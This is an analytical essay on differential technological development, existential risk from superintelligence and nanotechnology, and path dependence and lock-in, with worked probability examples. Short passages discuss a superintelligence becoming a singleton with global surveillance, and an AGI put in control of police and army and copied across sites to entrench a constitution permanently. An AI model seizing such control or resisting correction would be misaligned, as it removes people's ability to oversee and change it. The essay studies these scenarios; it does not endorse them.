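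The mismatch would be largest if research sped up enormously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a scenario in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years. Parliaments would have only those few years to react.

### Prerequisites, shared research and spillovers

How much people can change the order of technologies depends on how those technologies are connected. Sandberg thinks many develop slowly and independently, so their order is highly contingent. He uses the term "sleeping beauties" for technologies that people knew how to make long before they made them, such as semaphore systems for long-distance messages. He also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older.

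mRNA vaccines, which give the body genetic instructions for making a harmless part of a virus, are a more recent example. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme for Covid-19 vaccines, solved many problems of design and manufacture within months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, infers that the vaccines weren't ready earlier mainly because of a lack of resources, since the basic understanding already existed. If that is right, the technology could have been ready before the pandemic if it had received more money earlier. But the pandemic also brought urgency, so the same budget might have produced slower progress in a normal year.

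Prerequisites set firmer limits on which technology comes first. A telescope needs clear glass and a telegraph needs electricity, and no funding policy can reverse that order. Emanuel Swedenborg, the Swedish scientist and theologian, saw in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. The prerequisite is more a function than a particular device. A computer needs switches, but they can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors.

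Some protections cannot be put in place until the dangerous technology exists. Sandberg uses "safety technology" for something that modifies the risky technology itself, such as the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Nobody could have installed these locks before the weapons existed, so at best designers could have built them in from the start. The United States began introducing them in the 1960s, and military resentment slowed the work so much that some of the codes may have been all zeros.

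Other protections can be developed from a forecast of the danger, before the risky technology exists. For example, a large enough quantum computer would break nearly all the encryption now in use, and cryptographers are already developing methods that would withstand one. Sandberg uses "defensive technology" for protection that leaves the risky technology unchanged, as seat belts do with cars, and "substitute technology" for a less risky way to get the same benefit, such as clean energy in place of fossil fuels. Both kinds can in principle arrive before the risky technology has done much harm.

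Shared research inputs also limit reordering. Suppose an engineered pathogen and the vaccine against it both require cheaper DNA synthesis, after which the pathogen takes three more years and the vaccine six. Bringing cheap synthesis forward by five years brings both forward by five years, so the pathogen still comes first by three years. To change the order, one would have to fund the later work on the vaccine. If the protection is instead a law requiring companies to screen DNA orders, and its progress doesn't depend on the price of synthesis, then cheaper synthesis brings only the pathogen forward.

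The same science may still favour one side if the two sides have different budgets. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) observes that new capabilities usually start out expensive and get cheaper. At its peak, the atomic bomb project used about 0.1% of American workers and 0.2% of national output. Large groups can afford such capabilities first, so if governments defend and only small groups attack, defenders can use new science before attackers can. The bomb is an awkward example because a very large group built it as a weapon. If faster progress also makes each capability cheap sooner, defenders still get it first but have a shorter head start.

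Work on one technology can also speed up another through spillovers. Suppose a programme doubles the protective rate in the model, but its published research also raises the dangerous rate by half, from 4% to 6%. The chance that protection comes first is then 2/5 instead of 1/2. If the spillover doubles the dangerous rate, the chance falls back to 1/3, and if it triples that rate, the chance falls to 1/4. A programme improves the order only if it raises the protective rate by a larger percentage than the dangerous one. This is hard to check in advance, and Sandberg argues from examples without measuring how large such spillovers are.

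The same people can use a dual-use technology for good or bad purposes. Both uses become possible with the same invention, so there may be no order to change, though people can still change the conditions in which it arrives. Sandberg thinks trying to change the order of technologies is less likely to work for general-purpose ones, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed.

### Differential technological development

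In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom gave the name *differential technological development* to the attempt to change the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that anyone could prevent every violation of a ban on a commercially valuable technology in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and with self-replicating nanobots a single violation could be terminal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and potentially in what sequence.

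In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, protective gear and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before "offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers", which may be long after the first working weapon. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, adds that a monopoly can delay this spread further. ASML, a Dutch company, has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and Nielsen suspects that it might take others well over a decade to catch up. In such a case, defences have to be ready before the technology spreads, which is easier than having them ready before it is invented.

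Bostrom also anticipated the result that equal factors cancel. He wrote that developments that advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, although they may help against natural hazards. He made an exception for advances by countries "we identify as responsible", which would gain an advantage over potential enemies. Nielsen objects that even neutral developments shift power within a society towards people who work with technology.

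The paper's most surprising recommendation is to develop superintelligence early. Bostrom acknowledged its dangers but thought people would have to face them eventually. He wanted it to come before advanced nanotechnology because it could help defend against nanobots, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. Nielsen replies that this is far from obvious, because superintelligence might help the attackers more. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development. The worry in 2002 was nanotechnology, and he wonders how much people's view of what is protective depends on which danger they have heard about recently.

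Later writers widened the idea and then tried to make it more precise. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed prioritizing all risk-reducing intellectual progress, including philosophy, as quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. In 2019 Bostrom restated his principle with more emphasis on existential risk. He also considered and rejected the objection that the effort is futile because feasible technologies get developed anyway, according to the Effective Altruism Forum summary *differential technological development*.

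*Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues including Sandberg, brought the idea to people who study innovation policy. Their model was climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduced the harm from fossil fuels without a ban on energy. In the original version, they called for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". This emphasizes pairs of technologies, whereas Bostrom's wording suggests sorting them one by one into dangerous and beneficial. They also argued in that version that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, which makes sense if the harm depends on how many people have it.

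Sandbrink and colleagues made more modest claims for differential technology development as they revised their paper. Their 2022 abstract called it a "principle", but by December 2023 they were describing "one lens" that could suggest options for wider consideration. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name. When they announced the first version in *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they also saw merit in counting institutional design as technology. This matters for the order in which technologies arrive, because a policy that speeds up only laboratories may leave institutions behind.

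In the model, slowing a danger and hurrying a protection have the same effect on the odds, but they are not equally easy. On Sandberg's reading of the history, bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it and when one authority can decide. They tend to fail when anyone can develop it cheaply and out of sight. The US government's attempt to restrict advanced encryption in the 1990s failed largely because computer code is easy to copy. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans, which he compares to house locks that are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. The model supports this view, since if a ban only halves the dangerous technology's rate, the chance that protection comes first still rises to 1/2.

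Slowing a harmful technology also requires more agreement than speeding up a protective one. If 20 laboratories independently decide whether to build something harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Sandberg points out that the same effect favors protective technologies, because a project needs only one funder who sees its value. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that coordinating a delay of every risky technology may be difficult.

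The best-known efforts to speed up a technology were expensive. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, but they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power is a more encouraging case. Panel prices fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so early buyers helped solar compete with fossil fuels sooner. Extra money probably speeds up progress most in neglected fields, where researchers often learn the most from the first investigations.

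### Which technologies protect?

All of this assumes that people can tell the two kinds of technology apart. Nielsen's main criticism is that they often can't, especially in the long run. A shield against nuclear missiles seems defensive, but many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Vaccines can become weapons if one side denies them to the other. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. In 2019 Bostrom warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change.

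Sandberg is more hopeful, though he concedes that foresight can fail badly. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber. But he thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. He also says that people disagree less about what makes things safer than about whether a technology is good overall. Nielsen has found well-informed people who disagree about safety too, though he accepts that aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials are clear cases.

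An uncertain classification can still be useful. Suppose a funder picks the technology in the model that it believes is protective and doubles its rate. If the funder is right, the chance that protection comes first rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the funder is wrong, the chance falls to 1/5. On average, the funder improves the chance if it is right more than about 44% of the time. If protection already had a 2/3 chance of coming first, the funder would have to be right more than about 56% of the time. So judgment somewhat better than a coin toss may be enough, but it isn't clear that anyone's judgment is that good on the long-run questions that worry Nielsen. He recommends repeated, independent evaluations and wonders whether prediction markets could help.

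The task is harder when there are several dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of relying on faster defences because they would have to be effective in every relevant domain. If there were five independent dangers, and the defence against each had an even chance of arriving before it, the chance of all five defences arriving in time would be 1 in 32.

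An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, separates three reasons for delay that people often confuse. If only the order matters, it makes no difference whether a technology arrives in 5 years or 50, as long as protection against it is equally likely to come first. A later date is then only a rough sign that more protections will be ready. Gradual development is valuable partly because people can see what they are dealing with while they still have time to respond. Delay for its own sake gives time for norms, laws and protections that nobody has thought of yet. It is less targeted than trying to get one particular invention first, but it depends less on having picked the right one.

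Others may also react to an attempt to change the order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if a military power expects its rivals to complete a strong defence, it may feel pressure to strike before it loses its advantage. Announcing the defence could therefore make an attack come sooner.

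## Why the order matters when a catastrophe can fall between two inventions

Suppose again that a dangerous technology arrives in 2040 and the safeguard against it in 2043. If someone uses the dangerous technology in 2041 and kills everybody, the safeguard never arrives.

This is compatible with the technological completion conjecture, because the catastrophe ends the research the conjecture depends on. If people had survived, they would have had both inventions. A lesser disaster would only interrupt the research. If a war destroyed every laboratory but left survivors who could rebuild, they might finish the safeguard in 2143 instead. The order of the inventions would then have caused a century's delay and a great many deaths, without necessarily changing civilization's final outcome.

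Bostrom uses this point in *Superintelligence* (2014) against the view that steering research is futile. Scientists often argue that cutting a research budget achieves nothing, because somebody will develop any feasible technology. He notes that they almost never say this about budget increases, though by the same reasoning the extra money would be just as pointless. Self-interest may explain the double standard, and so may national interest, since a country that expects a technology's harm to come anyway might as well gain the small benefit of inventing it. Part of Bostrom's answer is that research may stop before everything has been invented.

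The conjecture also sets no limit on how long the safeguard may take, so people could go without protection for a long time. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a discussion from an online reading group on the book, includes the hot-air balloon among its suggested examples of inventions that could have come much earlier. People apparently flew paper lanterns on the same principle before AD 200, but nobody went up in a balloon until 1783. The organiser had not checked the examples, however, and a safeguard against an obvious danger would attract more effort than a balloon.

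### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom's main example pairs superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Advanced nanotechnology would let people build things with atomic precision, including bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. Nobody has built such a robot, but *Existential Risks* presents it as a way to destroy the biosphere. The paper gives two reasons to expect a dangerous interval between the invention of a destructive replicator and a worldwide defence against it. The replicator looks considerably easier to develop than the defence, and making one would not require rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could find.

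Bostrom wants superintelligence to come before nanotechnology because it could help protect people from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to protect them from superintelligence. If nanotechnology comes first, people face its risks and then, if they survive, those of superintelligence, rather than the risks of superintelligence alone. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

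By 2014 he had distinguished the order in which technologies arrive from the date they arrive. If the other dangers all come from future technologies, it matters that superintelligence arrives before them, but it may not matter much whether it arrives in 2050 or 2150. He also argued more broadly that superintelligence would nearly eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts and make accidents less likely. If it formed a singleton, meaning a single agent at the highest level of decision-making, it would also end wars and arms races.

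The figures in this example are invented, because Bostrom gives no probabilities for the two orders. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the risk from nanotechnology, humanity's chance is 80%.

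The better order stays the same even if superintelligence is more dangerous. With a 90% risk from superintelligence, the chance of survival would be 10% if it came first and 9% if it came second. Bostrom can therefore say that there might be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the riskiest technology of all.

### When the preference reverses

That case depends on superintelligence being equally risky whenever it arrives. But Bostrom himself thinks there are strong reasons to expect the risk to fall over several decades, mainly because researchers would have longer to work on the control problem (making a superintelligence do what its makers intend). When he wrote the book, people had only recently recognised the problem, and most of the best ideas for solving it were no more than about ten years old.

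Suppose nanotechnology comes first, and the later date for superintelligence allows preparation that halves its risk to 10%. Survival is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, slightly better than the 80% for the opposite order. The break-even point is a risk of about 11%. In general, if *n* is the risk from nanotechnology and *s* the risk from an early superintelligence, waiting is better when preparation brings the later risk below

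(*s* − *n*) / (1 − *n*).

If an early superintelligence had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, preparation would only need to reduce that to about 44% to make waiting the better choice. The danger of superintelligence is not in itself a reason to develop nanotechnology first, but it means that a modest proportional reduction in that danger is worth waiting for. If *n* is as large as *s*, however, even perfect preparation cannot make waiting the better choice.

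The table varies the assumptions, with the same invented starting figures.

| Order and assumption | Risk from nanotechnology | Risk from superintelligence | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first, no benefit from waiting | 10% | 20% | 72% |
| Superintelligence first, removes the other risk | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Nanotechnology first, preparation halves the later risk | 10% | 10% | 81% |
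| Superintelligence first, only halves the other risk | 5% | 20% | 76% |
| Superintelligence first, doubles the other risk | 20% | 20% | 64% |
| Both delayed, superintelligence still first | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The last row is the best because people get both the preferred order and the extra preparation. The two conflict in the example only because nanotechnology arrives on a fixed date. If people could also slow nanotechnology, they would not have to choose, though they would be exposed to any other existing dangers for longer.

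Those other dangers may be larger than Bostrom assumes. *Superintelligence 27*, a later post for the same reading group, reports an argument by Kenzi Amodei based on the apparent absence of alien civilizations. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, and no civilization has visibly spread from any of them, so some step between a star and a spacefaring civilization must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, it probably isn't runaway superintelligence, which would spread visibly through space. This suggests that something else, perhaps something nobody has thought of, tends to destroy civilizations first. If the risks that superintelligence would remove came to 30% instead of 10%, waiting could give at most a 70% chance of survival, and hurrying would give a better one.

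Readers of the post objected that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving the planet, and that the hard step may be far in our past, perhaps at the origin of cellular life. Amodei's argument also relies on a disputed way of reasoning from the fact that we exist. The argument is a reason to keep *n* uncertain, but hardly a reason to set it at 30%.

Bostrom's preferred order also depends on how nanotechnology would affect the risk from superintelligence. He admits in a note that people might do better to face an easier danger first. Having to manage nanotechnology could force governments to cooperate and build stronger institutions, which would leave them better prepared for superintelligence. In the example, nanotechnology first would be the safer order only if this experience brought the risk from superintelligence below the same 11%. He had also allowed an exception in *Existential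 Risks*, because nanotechnology would greatly help with uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running its structure on a computer. If superintelligence is much safer when it comes from uploaded people, that may be a reason to get nanotechnology first. But nanotechnology could also produce much faster computers, which might make it easier to build a superintelligence that nobody understands. If that raised the risk from superintelligence to 25%, survival with nanotechnology first would fall to 67.5%.

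The order also matters less when the gap between the two arrivals is short. Suppose the 10% risk from nanotechnology builds up evenly over twenty years, and superintelligence ends it on arrival. If superintelligence comes two years after nanotechnology, people face only about a 1% risk in the meantime, and survival is about 79%. Putting superintelligence first would then gain less than one percentage point. If developers did this by hastening superintelligence, they would lose at least two years of preparation. If those two years would have reduced the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 19%, survival would be more likely in the original order.

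These conditions make the 2003 conclusion look too confident, and Bostrom moved away from it. In 2014 he thought a later superintelligence was probably better from the standpoint of someone who gives future generations equal weight. His more recent work favors a faster schedule, but it sets future generations aside. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he argues that people alive today would often do best if developers moved fairly quickly to human-level AI and then paused briefly before deploying it fully. That analysis therefore does not settle which order gives humanity the best chance of a long future.

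### Technology coupling

Even if one order is clearly better, people may be unable to bring it about. Bostrom calls two technologies coupled when developing one tends strongly to lead to the other. The first may be a necessary step towards the second, or the second may be an obvious use of the first. Hurrying a good technology achieves nothing if people have to develop a terrible one first, and little if the good one leads immediately to a terrible one.

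Bostrom's example is whole brain emulation, the technology behind uploading. Suppose someone believes that emulated human minds would be safer than artificial intelligence designed from scratch, and so funds brain scanning and neuroscience. Long before anyone can copy a whole brain, engineers may learn enough from this research to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any person's mind. Bostrom thinks neuromorphic AI might be the worst of the three. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he says that efforts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before even partly succeeding.

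Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of survival is 85% if emulation comes first, 80% if designed AI comes first, and 70% if neuromorphic AI comes first. Designed AI would arrive first without a push for emulation, while the push would lead to either emulation or neuromorphic AI. The push improves the chance of survival only if it leads to emulation more than two-thirds of the time. If it leads to neuromorphic AI half the time, the average chance of survival falls from 80% to 77.5%, even though the funder was pursuing the best option.

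Emulation may also be coupled to AI because emulated researchers, who could work fast and in large numbers, would probably go on to develop it. Humanity would then face a second transition, and the risks would combine as they do for nanotechnology. If emulation carries a 10% risk and the AI that follows carries a 15% risk, the chance of survival is 76.5%, compared with 80% for going straight to AI at a 20% risk. Emulation is therefore worth putting first only if it makes the later transition much safer. *Superintelligence 27* lists some reasons why it might. The emulations would already be fast and numerous when AI arrived, so the change would be less abrupt, and minds closer to the AI in ability might control it more easily. According to the paper's summary of Bostrom's view, emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but the total effect is unclear.

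Superintelligence and nanotechnology are also coupled, so the numbers oversimplify Bostrom's main example. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he expects the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology we can now foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. Putting superintelligence first would therefore probably not give people decades to prepare for nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would follow soon afterwards, and the result would depend on who controlled it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sees the faster progress as an advantage, because it would shorten the time between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. That is plausible if one careful project controls the superintelligence, but if several rivals each have one, they may all get the weapons before anyone has the defences.

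There is some evidence that related fields advance together. In research presented at INET Oxford, an economics institute, researchers modelled how a field's rate of innovation depends on the fields that supply its knowledge, and tested the model on US patents from 1836 to 2017. Fields that supplied each other's knowledge tended to speed up and slow down together, and knowing the innovation rate in a field's knowledge base improved predictions for the field itself. Patents are only a rough measure of capabilities, and the pattern does not show that one invention inevitably leads to another. But it suggests that a funder will often find it hard to advance one field without also advancing related ones.

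Other funders can also undo a change in the order of inventions. In conversation notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015), Bostrom names gene synthesis and basic bacterial engineering as fields likely to increase existential risk, and says it is hard to tell whether any part of them would reduce it. If a funder did find a part that reduced the risk and paid for it, others might move their money elsewhere, and the order might then hardly change.

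### Can one technology remove another's risks?

The 80% figure assumes that a successful superintelligence completely removes the danger from nanotechnology. Nielsen's worry that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders is one reason to doubt this. If superintelligence only halves the danger, developing it first is still better in the example. If it leaves the danger unchanged, the order makes no difference, and if it increases the danger, nanotechnology should come first.

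Another objection, from a commenter in the reading group, is that if many people could make a weapon in secret, an AI could stop them all only by watching everyone, everywhere. The commenter asked whether a future of total central surveillance really had the least existential risk. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could both suppress terrorists and help create a permanently stable totalitarian regime. If the system that prevented nanotechnological attacks had a 10% chance of becoming an irremovable tyranny, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, the same as with nanotechnology first.

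A defence that depended less on catching people might avoid this. *Existential Risks* mentions an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the whole planet that would destroy dangerous replicators wherever they appeared, without anyone needing to know who released them. But somebody would still control machines spread over the entire world, and Bostrom warns that such defences would not prevent an arms race between states with nanotechnology. He cites an argument that this race would be less stable than the nuclear one because each side would gain more from building up quickly and striking first. A singleton would end that competition, but the safety would then come from having a single authority, which a superintelligence would not necessarily produce.

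Timing may be a larger problem for the simple model, which assumes that superintelligence starts protecting people almost as soon as it arrives. In practice, AI might be able to speed up weapons research before it could run a global defence, or before governments trusted it to run one. That could create a dangerous interval even if superintelligence was on its way. Forethought's *Our research* argues that people cannot always leave the challenges of very rapid AI progress to later AI systems, and it includes new weapons of mass destruction among those challenges.

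Protection against nanotechnology might not require superintelligence. If people used narrower tools to build a working defence before anyone made a dangerous replicator, they would remove the 10% risk and still have time to prepare for superintelligence. If that preparation halved the risk from superintelligence, the chance of survival would be 90%, as in the best row of the table. Bostrom considered the defence harder to build than the weapon, so this may not be feasible. But people who hurry superintelligence so that it can protect them from nanotechnology give up, among other things, the chance that a defence built with narrower tools would have worked.

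## How an early lead can fix a lasting outcome

The order in which two technologies arrive can matter even if both arrive and nobody dies. Suppose two ways of doing the same job become available a few years apart. If each person who adopts the first makes it more attractive to the next person, the second may never catch up, even though anyone can choose it. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on earlier events as well as on present costs and tastes. An early lead changes civilization's trajectory only if it lasts, and it matters only if the other outcome would have been better or worse.

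### Copying an earlier adopter

The simplest model is an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The mathematician George Pólya used the model for the spread of disease. The balls can also stand for people who have adopted one of two technologies, in which case each newcomer picks an earlier adopter at random and copies that person's choice.

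The first newcomer moves one technology's share from 50% to 67%, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shares therefore settle down, but at a level that is not fixed in advance. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the standard result that, in an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so the two technologies are equally likely to end with the majority.

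Now suppose one technology starts with five adopters and the other with one. If the two start with *a* and *b* adopters, the probability density of the first one's final share *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) × (1−*x*)^(*b*−1), which in this case is 5*x*⁴. The chance that the leader ends up with less than half is the area under that curve from 0 to 1/2, which is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

The leader therefore ends with the majority with probability 31/32, or about 97%.

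Luck can produce such a lead. If red and black start with one adopter each, the chance that the next four people all choose red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or one in five. An earlier start can also produce it, if red gains five users before black gains its first. A four-adopter lead matters much less in a larger market. With 50 adopters against 46, the leader's chance of keeping the majority is only about 66%.

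The trailing technology in this urn never stops gaining users, because somebody always copies one of its existing users eventually. A monopoly requires stronger feedback. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, review urns in which the next adopter chooses a technology with probability proportional to *k*^β, where *k* is its current number of adopters. Pólya's urn is the case β = 1. Suppose the leader has five adopters and its rival has one, which gives the leader an 83% share. If β is 2, the next adopter chooses the leader with probability 96%, so its share tends to grow. If β is 1/2, that probability is only 69%, so its share tends to shrink.

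If β is above 1, one technology eventually wins every new adopter. For example, if β is 2 and one technology starts with five users and the other with one, the trailing technology has about an 80% chance of never gaining another user. Two equally attractive technologies end up with equal shares if β is below 1, however many users each had at the start.

### Increasing returns

People usually have better reasons than imitation for choosing what others have chosen. For example, engineers learn from a technology's users and make the next version more reliable. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this process in a working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and later in a journal article, Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. He assumed that nobody owns the technologies and that each person chooses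 once, based on what each technology offers at that moment.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example in *Path Dependence*. Half the population prefers technology A, half prefers B, and people adopt in random order. At the start, people's favourite is worth 10 to them and the alternative 8. Each technology then gains 1 in value for every ten people who have adopted it. While the two are nearly level, everyone picks their favourite, so each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A, and everyone chooses A from then on.

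If A and B start level, one of them wins after about 400 adoptions on average, and each has a 50% chance. A head start of ten adoptions raises A's chance to 75%. If more than 20 people adopt A before B reaches the market, B never gets any users, even though half the population would have preferred it.

In that example neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case in which one of them is, once enough people use it:

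| Number who have already adopted it | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 4, and that choice makes A still better for the second person. Nobody adopts B, although after 90 adoptions it would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A. At the beginning, a government could make B win by compensating about 20 people for choosing it, at a total cost of 63 units. After 90 people have adopted A, the government would have to compensate about 50 people, at a cost of about 383. A subsidy too small to close the gap doesn't change anyone's choice, which is why Arthur thought ordinary taxes and subsidies often couldn't reverse lock-in.

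The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody would have a reason to pay the 63 units. If B had an owner, the owner could sell it below cost to the first 20 customers and raise the price later. On their view, an inferior technology survives only if replacing it would cost more than the switch is worth, in which case keeping it isn't wasteful. Puffert replies that people facing a new technology know roughly what is in the table's first column but have to guess the rest.

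### QWERTY

The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY typewriter keyboard the standard example in 1985. Its designers arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming on a kind of machine that soon went out of use. David argued that QWERTY won because schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists trained on them, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s came too late to replace it, although Arthur repeated a report that Dvorak was 35% faster.

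Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak. The dramatic claims came from dubious experiments, and the ergonomic studies they cited put the advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. They also concluded that retraining typists would never pay for itself. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, has since estimated the difference at about 10%.

Puffert accepts the point about retraining but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's explanation of how QWERTY won. They argued that other manufacturers could have offered typing lessons with their machines, but didn't show that any did. So early events may well have decided which keyboard won. Chance has the most influence when the alternatives are nearly equal, but then it matters little which one wins, so QWERTY is poor evidence that early leads do serious harm.

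### When research follows the leader

In Arthur's model, technologies improve because people use them. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous (2012), instead models an economy in which scientists choose which technology to improve. The economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one that damages the environment, and each scientist works on whichever they expect to be more profitable.

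Scientists build on earlier work in their own field, so an improvement to the more advanced technology is worth more to begin with. That technology may also have the larger market. On the other hand, the input from the backward technology is scarcer, so it sells for a higher price. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily producers replace one input with the other when relative prices change. If the two fields are otherwise equally promising, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is approximately

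(*A*c / *A*d)^((1−α)(ε−1)),

where *A*c and *A*d are the productivities of the two technologies and α is the share of machines in the cost of making each input.

With α = 1/3 and ε = 3, the exponent is 4/3, so if clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns only about 40% as much as dirty research. Scientists all work on dirty technology, and the gap widens. A subsidy that multiplies the return on clean research by a little more than 2.5 would lead them to switch. If clean technology then improved by 2% a year while dirty technology stood still, it would catch up in about 35 years. After that, scientists would keep choosing clean research without a subsidy, so a temporary policy would have changed the direction of research permanently. A government that waited to introduce the subsidy would have to keep it in place for longer.

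This works only if ε is greater than 1, meaning that the inputs are substitutes. If ε is 1/2, the less advanced technology earns about 26% more, so research returns to whichever field has fallen behind and the subsidy has no lasting effect.

Preventing environmental disaster takes more than redirecting research. In the long run, use of the dirty input falls only if ε is greater than 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in this example. If ε is 1.2, every doubling of clean productivity eventually raises use of the dirty input by about 15%, because demand for both inputs grows as the economy gets richer. The temporary subsidy would still permanently change what scientists work on, but the damage would continue unless the government also adopted a permanent policy, such as a tax on the dirty input.

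The lead lasts forever only because the model assumes that the same two inputs compete for all time. The model also leaves out the spillovers between fields discussed earlier. If engineers working on clean technology could use what others learned from dirty technology, or the reverse, progress in the leading technology would also advance its rival.

### Decades, or as long as civilization

QWERTY dates from 1873, and the railway gauge that George Stephenson adopted from horse-drawn coal carts has lasted about two centuries. Neither seems likely to last for a million years. Replacing a standard is a one-time cost, but the benefits recur every year, so they can eventually exceed it. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's railways to the gauge used in the rest of Europe. If conversion saved a hypothetical $10 million a year, it would take 500 years to pay for itself.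 A government is unlikely to approve that, but 500 years is short compared with the futures that Ord and Beckstead consider. Spain may well stop using railways before then, which would also end its use of the gauge.

An arrangement can last as long as civilization only if the chance that it ends in any given year is tiny. With a 1% annual risk of ending, an arrangement has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it needs an annual risk below about one in 1.4 million. No political institution has come close. Founders die and their heirs want other things. Even if the heirs keep the arrangement, invaders or new inventions may change it.

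In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that technology could remove these causes of change. He suggests that history can be wildly unpredictable for a long time and then settle, like a roulette ball. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that predictably change the future's expected value. He prefers "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because "lock-in" suggests that nobody could change course. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could do so at any time but never do.

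His first mechanism is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A dominant power could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, put it in control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. As its successors learned and changed, the authorities could reload the original and ask it whether those successors were still faithful to the constitution.

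Copying can greatly reduce the annual risk of loss. A single copy with a 1% chance of destruction each year would last about a century on average. If there were ten copies at independent sites, and any lost copies were replaced each year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10²⁰. Real sites wouldn't be independent, since one war could destroy them all, and perfect copies of a badly designed goal would preserve the mistake. Still, a paper constitution has no comparable protection against the people who interpret it.

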